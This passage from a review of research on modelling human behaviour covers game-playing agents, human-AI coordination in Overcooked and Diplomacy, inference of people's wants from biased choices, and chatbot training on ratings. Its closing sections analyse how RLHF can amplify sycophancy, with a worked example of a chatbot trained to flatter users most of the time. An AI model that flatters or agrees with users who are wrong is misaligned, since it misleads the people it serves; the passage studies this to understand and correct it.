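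There was therefore no proof that Pluribus would do well against five people. Its success is an experimental finding about poker, and self-play has had less lasting success elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm note that AIs had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the AIs with practice. They suggest that the AIs may have had weaknesses people could exploit because their training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

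When the players share some interests, the cautious strategy can be safe but useless. In the ultimatum game, the proposer's worst case is a refusal, which pays nothing whatever the offer, so planning for the worst gives no reason to prefer offering $50 to offering $1. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise for games with more than two players or shared interests. The agent assumes that each opponent will probably play a best response, but that there is a small probability they will do whatever hurts the agent most. If the agent has a model of how an opponent behaves, that model can replace the worst case. A forecast of human behaviour is therefore useful in these games, and a more accurate one lets the agent give up less for safety.

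The guarantee also requires a known objective. A poker program can measure its success in chips and ignore whether its opponent is playing for money or for fun. An assistant that manages the lottery player's budget has no such score. Its task is to get the player more of what the player wants, so it can't guarantee a minimum result without some idea of what the player wants.

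## Working with people whose habits differ from the agent's

In a two-player zero-sum game such as two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy protects a program against any opponent. An agent that shares a goal with a person has no such protection, because it succeeds only if its actions fit the person's. Premise 1, that an agent must predict people to reach its goals, should therefore be strongest here.

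### Two equally good conventions

Suppose a delivery robot and a person walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Otherwise they block each other. The table shows the payoff both receive.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Robot keeps right | 0 | 1 |

It is an equilibrium for the person and the robot both to keep left, and also for both to keep right. Swapping the words "left" and "right" would leave the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping left is an equally good argument for keeping right. If the person keeps left with probability p, the robot earns p on average by keeping left and 1 − p by keeping right, so it should keep left if p is more than one half. But p is a fact about people, and the robot can't deduce it from the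 game, however much it computes. Tossing a coin would earn it 0.5 on average, whatever p is.

The missing fact can be easy to learn. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that 95% of people keep left or that 95% keep right. After it sees one person keep left, the odds are 19 to 1 that most people keep left, and keeping left will earn about 0.9 on average.

Self-play doesn't teach an agent which convention people follow. Two copies of an agent settle on left or right by chance, and after that neither gains by switching alone. Two agents trained separately would match only half the time. If a task involved ten independent choices of this kind, they would match on all of them about once in 1,000 times. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the cooperative card game Hanabi, where agents came to use the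 hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would have understood immediately.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that self-play can't guarantee good results with people in cooperative games, even with infinite computing power and memory. This limit applies to what an agent can work out without observing people. A learner like AIXI, which updates on what it sees, could pick up the custom in the corridor after a few encounters.

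### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that make coordination difficult, for example by being so cramped that the cooks collide.

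They compared three main kinds of agent. The self-play agent learned with a copy of itself. The population-trained agent learned in a group of three, in which altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The human-aware agent learned with an imitation of a person. To build the imitation, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network on half of the games to predict a player's next action. The agent then learned by trial and error to score as many points as possible with the imitation as its partner. In most kitchens the agent started with self-play, because agents that started with the imitation tended to let their partner do all the work.

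A second imitation, built from the other half of the recordings, stood in for people in the first test. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the stand-in. With the stand-in, the human-aware agent did much better than either, although not as well as an agent that had trained with the stand-in itself.

Some failures came from habits like those in the corridor. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited beside it while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

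A model of people can also do harm if the agent relies on it being exact. The researchers built a planner that calculated almost perfect moves for a given model of its partner. It did well when it had the exact model of the stand-in, but when it had the slightly different imitation instead, it often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing.

The human-aware agent had a smaller advantage with real people. In a study with 60 participants, each of whom played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens, it scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the remaining two. Its overall lead over both was statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do. The imitation was also a poor model of people in two of the kitchens.

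The researchers excluded 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When the uncooperative games were included, the agent's lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Those games arguably belong in the test, since a machine that works with people will meet some who want to see how it fails.

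The imitation may have helped only because it behaved more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might make up most of the difference without human data.

### Simulated partners instead of human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues presented Fictitious Co-Play, the main alternative to a human model, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that the agents would settle on different habits, and saved each one before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners with a range of habits and skill levels. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. The partners had stopped learning, so the new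 agent had to adapt to them.

In a study with 114 people, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play delivered significantly more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with an imitation of people, and participants preferred it to all three. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

This is good evidence that an agent can work well with people without any data about them, at least in these kitchens, but weaker evidence that human data are unnecessary. The researchers recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and trained the imitation on half of the data, so the human-aware agent had much less to learn from than the one in the 2019 study.

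The winning agent, Fictitious Co-Play, also trained with half-trained and untrained partners, and these were essential. When paired with an agent that imitated a person, it averaged 10.6 deliveries, while a version trained only with the 32 fully trained agents averaged 4.7. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Training with competent partners whose habits differed was therefore not enough. The agent also had to learn what to do when a partner was bad at the task, although the bad partners didn't have to be bad in the way people are.

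Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, argue that this won't be enough for tasks where the details of human error matter. To make better use of scarce human data, they start from the assumption that people usually act more like experts than like random players. A model of people can then begin as a copy of a good self-play agent and learn from human games how people differ from it. Agents trained with such models worked better with unfamiliar partners in new kitchens than those trained with ordinary imitations, but the partners were simulated.

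Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested the wide range of situations that the 2019 study had not. They trained a single self-play agent in a constantly changing series of randomly generated kitchens. In a study with 80 people, it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, even though only Fictitious Co-Play had trained in the two test kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with unfamiliar partners.

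E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions, scored even higher with people in kitchens it had trained in. But people rated the agent trained in changing kitchens more highly. It collided with them less and adapted to them more. Jha and colleagues think this adaptation may also explain its lower score, because an agent that goes along with a person's bad plan delivers fewer soups.

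But changing the kitchens doesn't remove the problem of conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a game much like the corridor, in which two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two places. Agents that had trained by self-play on many pairs of places coped well with new places. With unfamiliar partners in new places, however, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a variety of partners.

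Zhang and colleagues then varied both the kitchens and the partners when training an agent in Overcooked. The agent trained with six partners, each saved at an early, middle and late stage, and also learned to predict what would happen next. In a study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and the earlier agent trained in changing kitchens. The study did not include E3T, so it isn't clear which method works best with people.

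Although the agent had no human data, it predicted people's movements better than chance. It also estimated its partner's skill, and its estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game. In one situation, the agent is holding an onion near a pot that contains one onion, and a pot further away contains two. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to the partner. With an unskilled one, it tends to walk to the other pot so that at least one soup gets made.

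### Diplomacy

A kitchen has few conventions. Five independent choices between two habits give 32 combinations, so as few as 32 partners might cover most of them. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games may need an unrealistically large number of partners.

Diplomacy is one such game. Seven players control armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. Everyone writes down their orders in secret, and all the moves happen at once. Players can rarely make progress alone, so they have to support each other's attacks. Support is wasted unless it exactly matches the other player's order. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they can make agreements only through their moves.

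Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck. (Its play was still far from an equilibrium. A program trained to exploit it beat it about 90% of the time, but the human players didn't find its weaknesses, although they could practise against it as much as they liked.)

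The same method gave very different results with seven players, who would each average 14.3% if equally skilled. The table shows one agent's average score against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
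| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly as an outsider in a group that played the other's way, so weakness alone doesn't explain DORA's losses. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the result to the game's many equilibria. In the two-player game, one equilibrium is as good as another, but with seven players, an agent that supports the attack its own group would have made gains nothing if the others have different customs and don't make that attack.

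The last two rows of the table count against using such failures as evidence for the main argument. Both versions of DORA learned by the same method and had no human biases, yet they couldn't work with each other. Idealised optimisers from two different societies could have the same trouble in the corridor. An agent can therefore need to learn about people for reasons that don't depend on premise 2, that people depart from expected utility.

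An agent that started from human games and then improved by self-play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. Results were best when the candidate moves still came from a network trained on human games. Otherwise, the agent tended to drift away from how people play.

### Staying close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a way to control this drift. Let τ(a) be the probability that an imitation of people gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's average value given what the other players are likely to do. The agent chooses its own probabilities, π(a), to maximise:

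Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the agent's expected score. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero if the agent plays exactly like the imitation and grows as the two diverge. The number λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for diverging.

To find the best probabilities, define a candidate:

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

Z is the total of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all the actions, so the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ log(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ log Z. With this in place of Q(a), the quantity to maximise becomes:

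λ log Z − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π\*(a))

The agent can't change the first term. The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). If the imitation gave every action the same probability, this would be the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1/λ.

Suppose there are three possible moves. People choose A 70% of the time, B 29% of the time, and C, an odd move, only 1% of the time. A is worth only 0.20, while B is worth 0.25 and C is worth 0.26.

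| λ | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9% | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 40.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At λ = 1 the agent copies people, including their preference for the worst move. At λ = 0.001 it almost always plays the odd move, C, for a gain of 0.01, which may be smaller than the error in its estimates. At λ = 0.01 it mostly plays B, the better of the two moves that people often make, and C would need to be worth at least 0.034 more than B for the agent to play it most often.

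Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses different values of λ for predicting and for acting. It assumes that the other players have a range of values, from low ones for near-experts to high ones for people who play much like the imitation. Except on the first turn, it uses a very low value for its own moves, so it can expect human-like play from others without having to play that way itself.

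In a tournament with 62 people, each of the 200 games had six human players and one AI agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, staying closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
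| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, with more freedom to depart from it | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, so the gap between DORA and the two Diplodocus agents is unlikely to be luck. However, DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it was an average player among people. That is poor only compared with its results in the two-player game.

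The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is too small to be conclusive, but it was larger in games among AI agents, where the Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%. BRBot learned to beat an imitation of human play that makes more blunders than people do. Diplodocus corrects for this by assuming that people tend to avoid very bad moves. An agent can therefore do worse by expecting too much human error or too little.

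When the players can talk, they also need a shared language, which is itself a convention. A self-play agent would have no reason to invent English from the rules of Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers the other players' intentions from their messages and writes messages to further its plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

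These games show that an agent with access to human conventions can cooperate with people in a game with far too many possible conventions for it to guess the right ones. They don't show how much of Cicero's success came from its language and how much from its planning.

### Conventions and mistakes

The agents in these experiments had to deal with both conventions and mistakes. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a person could do better by changing their behavior while everyone else kept theirs. Where everyone keeps left, a driver could not do better by switching to the right, so keeping left is a convention. Overlooking ice on the road is a mistake, because a driver could do better by noticing it whatever other drivers do. A self-driving car should keep left too, but it should only allow for the other driver's mistake, perhaps by leaving more room.

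Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model mistakes like the driver's in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. In their simulation, a car that drives onto ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The best route avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one of them, and a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting parked cars. The researchers could estimate such tendencies from the routes of simulated drivers. Their estimates were better for a habit of ignoring traffic cones, which carry only a small penalty when hit, than for a habit of ignoring parked cars, because drivers have a strong reason to notice parked cars whatever their habits.

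An agent may be able to anticipate some mistakes without data on the people it will meet. Limits on attention affect everyone, and the half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play were a useful, if crude, substitute for unskilled people. Conventions are harder to predict, because people could just as well have settled on different ones. The agent has to observe a convention, read about it, or try enough possibilities to recognise the one people are using.

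The formula behind Diplodocus can treat conventions and blunders differently even though τ, the imitation of people, contains both. In a corridor where 95% of people keep left, keeping left has a high Q because other people do the same, so the agent keeps left even at a low λ. A common blunder has a low Q, so the agent avoids it at a low λ. This works only if the agent calculates Q assuming that the other players will continue to behave like people. If it calculated Q from games against itself, keeping left might look like a blunder.

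The agent also needs to know what the person is trying to achieve. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves to make than onion soup. Partners trained only to maximise the score all make onion soup, so an agent trained with them has never seen anyone use tomatoes. When its human partner starts a tomato soup, the agent ruins it. The person may dislike onions, in which case a helpful agent should fetch the tomatoes, even though making tomato soup is a mistake when judged by the score.

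## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

An agent can predict a person's movements well without knowing what the person wants. Reward inference means working out what someone wants from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow will be right, but if it infers that they value smoking, it will be wrong about what matters most for helping them.

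### Bayes' rule and the ticket buyer

A human model gives the probability of a person's choices if the person has certain wants and a certain planner, the process that turns wants into actions. Reward inference uses Bayes' rule to go in the other direction:

P(U, d | choices) ∝ P(choices | U, d) × P(U, d)

U is the person's utility function, d is the planner, and the last term is the prior. Many methods fix d in advance, usually as noisy rationality, and infer only U.

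Suppose the buyer of the $2 lottery ticket buys one every week for ten weeks. The table compares four explanations for these purchases, all with β = 1 and utility in dollars. The last uses prospect theory's value for the ticket, +2.2.

| Explanation | Chance of buying in a given week | Chance of buying ten weeks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money and judges the odds correctly | 27% | 0.0002% |
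| Wants to lose money | 73% | 4.4% |
| Wants money, but also gets $3 worth of fun from each draw | 88% | 28% |
| Wants only money, but overweights small chances | 90% | 35% |

An observer that assumes noisy rationality can consider only the first three explanations. If it starts by thinking them equally likely, it ends up 87% sure that the buyer enjoys the draw and 13% sure that the buyer wants to lose money. The probability that the buyer wants only money drops to about six in a million.

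With the fourth explanation added, the observer now assigns a 52% probability to overweighting and 42% to enjoyment, which call for different kinds of help. Observing more purchases would do little to show which is right, because both explanations predict them almost equally well. If the fun were worth $3.20 instead of $3, the predictions would be identical.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's wants, beliefs and biases together. The main bias was hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of a reward by a number that grows with the delay. If that number is one plus the days of waiting, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, they will change their mind and take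 the $100.

In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose the donut is worth 10 to her and the café meal 16, and that she divides each option's value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. When she sets off, the donut is three steps away and counts as 2.5, while the meal is five steps away and counts as 2.7, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts as 10 and the meal, still two steps away, counts as 5.3, so she eats there. Liking donuts more than the café meal doesn't explain her route, because another branch of the same donut shop was closer to where she started.

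Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Her detour could have other explanations. If the route passes a closed noodle shop, for example, she may have gone there first without knowing it was closed. The program gives each possible explanation a probability.

In another test, the same person went to the donut shop twice and to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as a random mistake. When 50 people saw the same three walks, 54% of them said the person preferred the café.

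So a richer planner can reverse the conclusion about what someone wants, but the test is weak evidence that the reversal is right. The 54% result is close to an even split, and the walker was imaginary, so the program could only be compared with other people's guesses.

### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting was the student's only bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

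Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner from data. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any behaviour fits any wants if the planner can be anything. They therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across many similar tasks. They also gave one version of the program the person's wants in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. Another version received none of the wants but started with a rational planner and adjusted it.

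The tasks were mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve simulated demonstrators. Six chose without random noise, and five of those had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six used the same planners with noise added. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred wants. The table averages the published results for each group.

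| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed rational | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Neural network, assumed rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural network, assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural network, learned from tasks with known wants | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural network, started as rational and then adjusted | 87% | 86% | 86% |

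Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network, which only approximates good planning, "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. That holds for demonstrators without noise, where an exact planner that wrongly assumed rationality scored 96% and the learned planners scored 87%. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did far worse than the learned ones. Because real people are noisy, the results support learning more than the paper's conclusion suggests, although an exact planner designed for noisy demonstrators might have done better still.

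The experiment also shows that a program can be good at predicting choices and bad at inferring the wants behind them. When the researchers dropped the rational starting point and trained the planner and the wants together from scratch, acting on the inferred wants earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting a rational demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed, with 72% accuracy. With the same demonstrator, acting on the wants inferred by the exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward, but that planner predicted only 26% of the moves. (Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the accuracy figures.) A designer who chose between these two programs by how well they predicted moves would therefore have picked the one that was much worse at inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

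### What errors can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's choices can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational person's choices. They simulated people with eight departures from rationality, including random noise, optimism and several kinds of short-sightedness, and gave an observer an exact model of each. Seven of the eight, at some strength, let the observer infer more than perfect rationality did.

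Imperfect choices can reveal more about what people want than rational ones, because rational people with different wants often do the same thing. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the preferences were, so the observer did no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For this driver, the observer gave the true preferences a probability of about 50% on a suitable average, compared with 25% for guessing.

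Random noise can help in the same way. Suppose one person gets 50 cents' worth of pleasure from each lottery ticket, after subtracting its price, and another gets $2 worth. If both choose flawlessly, both buy a ticket every week. If their choices are noisy, with β = 1, the first buys in 62% of weeks and the second in 88%, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell them apart. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for decisions between two options with uncertain outcomes. It shows that preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, and that this can work even if the person decides imperfectly. For example, a doctor's decisions in borderline cases reveal much more than those in obvious cases about how bad the doctor considers a missed illness compared with needless treatment.

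In Chan and colleagues' simulations, only the bias modelled on prospect theory was never more informative than perfect rationality. That model included loss aversion but not the overweighting of small probabilities, so the result doesn't show whether a lottery player's bias would be informative.

These benefits depend on having the right model. When the observer assumed noisy rationality but the person had a systematic bias, inferring preferences from behaviour could be worse than keeping the prior. In the ticket buyer example, an observer that doesn't consider overweighting starts with a one-in-three belief that the buyer wants only money. If the buyer does want only money, each purchase makes the observer believe it less.

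The model of a person's bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many of the simulations, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength still inferred preferences much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none. This is more encouraging for designers than the student example, but it comes only from simulations of people with one bias each.

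### Overestimating how rational people are

A simpler remedy is to keep noisy rationality and measure β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting β too high does much more harm than setting it too low.

They give a short proof of why. If a person makes the best choice, their true wants explain it at least as well as any other wants, whatever β is. If the person makes a choice that is worse by an amount L, the probability of that choice under their true wants is at most exp(−βL). This bound shrinks exponentially as β rises, so a high β makes an ordinary mistake strong evidence against the person's true wants.

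Suppose an observer thinks the ticket buyer is equally likely to want money or to want to lose it. One purchase multiplies the odds that the buyer wants to lose money by e^β. The observer then becomes 73% sure that the buyer wants to lose money if β = 1, and 99% sure if β = 5.

Fitting β to a person's behaviour also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness, though usually less than knowing the bias itself. It did not help with optimism. The best β for an optimist changed with the person's goals, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to another, whereas the best β for a short-sighted person stayed about the same. Someone who buys lottery tickets because winning feels likely may be closer to the optimist.

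Some of the harm that Chan and colleagues found may also come from a high β. Their noisy-rationality observer used β = 10, and a lower value might have made it less confident in its wrong inferences.

Ghosal and colleagues tested their method on seven people, who steered through a slippery maze and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved inference from the steering, which was hard, but not from the comparisons, which were easy. Seven people are too few to show how widely this result holds. The method also needs a calibration stage in which people pursue a goal already given to the machine, and someone who steers well towards an assigned goal may not be equally good at pursuing their own.

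### Memory, attention and the ability to check

Recent work tries to estimate the cause of a person's errors. In *More Than Irrational*, simulated users see an object in one room and must then walk to the matching object elsewhere. A user who forgets quickly may go back to look again, which would seem pointless to an observer that assumed perfect memory. A program tries different rates of forgetting and keeps those that explain the user's moves. The average error in its estimates fell by 90% within 45 steps, although users with a 40% and a 60% chance of forgetting at each step were hard to tell apart at first.

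An assistant then used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly left alone users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones which way to go, since they would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

An observer with no concept of forgetting or inattention can sometimes explain the resulting mistakes by inferring a strange want, such as a liking for ice in a driver who fails to notice it. Banerjee and colleagues found that this doesn't always work. They gave a standard reward-inference program 100 routes by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice, and let it explain them with a liking for ice, random errors and a different discount rate. Its best imitation of the driver was too erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The imitation also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about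 equally often. The pattern of someone's mistakes can therefore be evidence against a false explanation, at least when the possible wants are limited.

The same researchers estimated drivers' attention habits in road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving per driver. The other cars followed their recorded paths, but the drivers under study were again simulated. Both here and in the memory experiment, the program was given the person's goal. That makes the problem much easier than the ticket buyer's, where both the goal and the error are unknown.

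Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, infer both a person's goal and how hard the person finds it to judge suggestions. A programmer may reject a large change to some code because it is bad, or because checking it would take all day. In their model, the probability that someone accepts a proposal is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(G − ρD²)))

G is how much a proposal would improve things for the person, and D is how far it departs from the current state. ρ measures how hard it is for the person to check large changes, and κ measures how consistently the person responds. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, a proposal with a gain of 3 at a distance of 2 has an 86% chance of acceptance, while a better one, with a gain of 4 at a distance of 4, has only a 31% chance. An assistant that ignored the difficulty of checking would take a rejection of the better proposal as evidence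 that the person disliked it.

In a simulated task where checking proposals took the user a lot of effort, an assistant that planned two proposals ahead and learned from the answers reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs. An assistant with the same model of the user that considered only the next proposal succeeded in 21.5%, and one that knew everything about the user succeeded in 99%. When checking took little effort, planning ahead did not help. Zhu and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that an assistant learns most about how much effort checking takes from a proposal the person will probably reject. An assistant that only tries to please its user will therefore learn less about that person's limits.

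### Training chatbots on ratings

Companies do reward inference on a large scale when they train chatbots on people's ratings. The program that scores the answers is called a reward model. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, explain, developers usually fit its scores, r, to the raters' choices between two answers, A and B, with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

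A reward model trained on raters' choices between two options assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether raters prefer A because it is more useful or only because it is more flattering.

The next stage can make a small bias much larger. The company trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty λ for moving away from its original behaviour. The same trade-off kept Diplodocus close to human play, so the best policy again multiplies each original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results.

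Suppose the original chatbot gives a flattering answer 10% of the time and a correct one 90% of the time, and that raters prefer the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons. Training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 58, so the chatbot flatters 87% of the time, even though raters preferred the correct answer in 40% of comparisons.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically, using "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with users when they are wrong. The paper identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when the learned scores will favour agreement over correctness. Its remedy is to consider only policies no more sycophantic than the original chatbot, and choose the one closest to the usual RLHF result. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the concern to changes in the raters' state, which could affect the learned scores in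 the same way.

### Prospect theory as a training method

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry approach. It needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer and borrows the idea of gains and losses from prospect theory. The reward of an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it since training began:

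r = log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π₀ is the original chatbot and π is the current one. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers that the current chatbot gives. The value of an answer is then:

v = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r − z))) for a good answer
v = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(z − r))) for a bad answer

Training raises the average value, so good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The number b controls how quickly the value levels off. At b = 0.1, an answer 50 units from the reference point has about 1/38 of the influence of one at the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps the chatbot ignore mislabelled answers, although it could also make the chatbot ignore hard but important ones.

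KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO) on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. DPO is a widely used method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In one test, KTO raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. Replacing KTO's curved value function with a straight line lowered the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

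This is good evidence that KTO trains capable models, but little evidence that it infers people's wants more accurately. The method leaves out probability weighting, because raters never see the full range of answers a chatbot might give. By default, it gives good and bad answers equal weight, and the researchers generally found it best to give good answers as much weight or slightly more, whereas loss aversion would give bad answers more. Above all, it treats the rater's label as the thing to maximise. If a rater marks a flattering answer as good, KTO makes flattery more likely, as the Bradley-Terry approach does. Correcting the error would require a model of how raters come to like answers that don't serve them.

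### How much raters reward flattery

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how strong this preference is and whether it is a mistake. It used an automated grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the grader's judgments matched those of the human majority 92% of the time.

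| Source of ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach chatbots to flatter people.

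Raters may still be partly to blame. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The difference may come from who the raters were or what the researchers asked them to do. A 59% preference is also close to the 60% in the example above, so training could turn it into a much stronger habit. Even ratings that reward agreement for good reasons could teach a chatbot to favour agreement in general.

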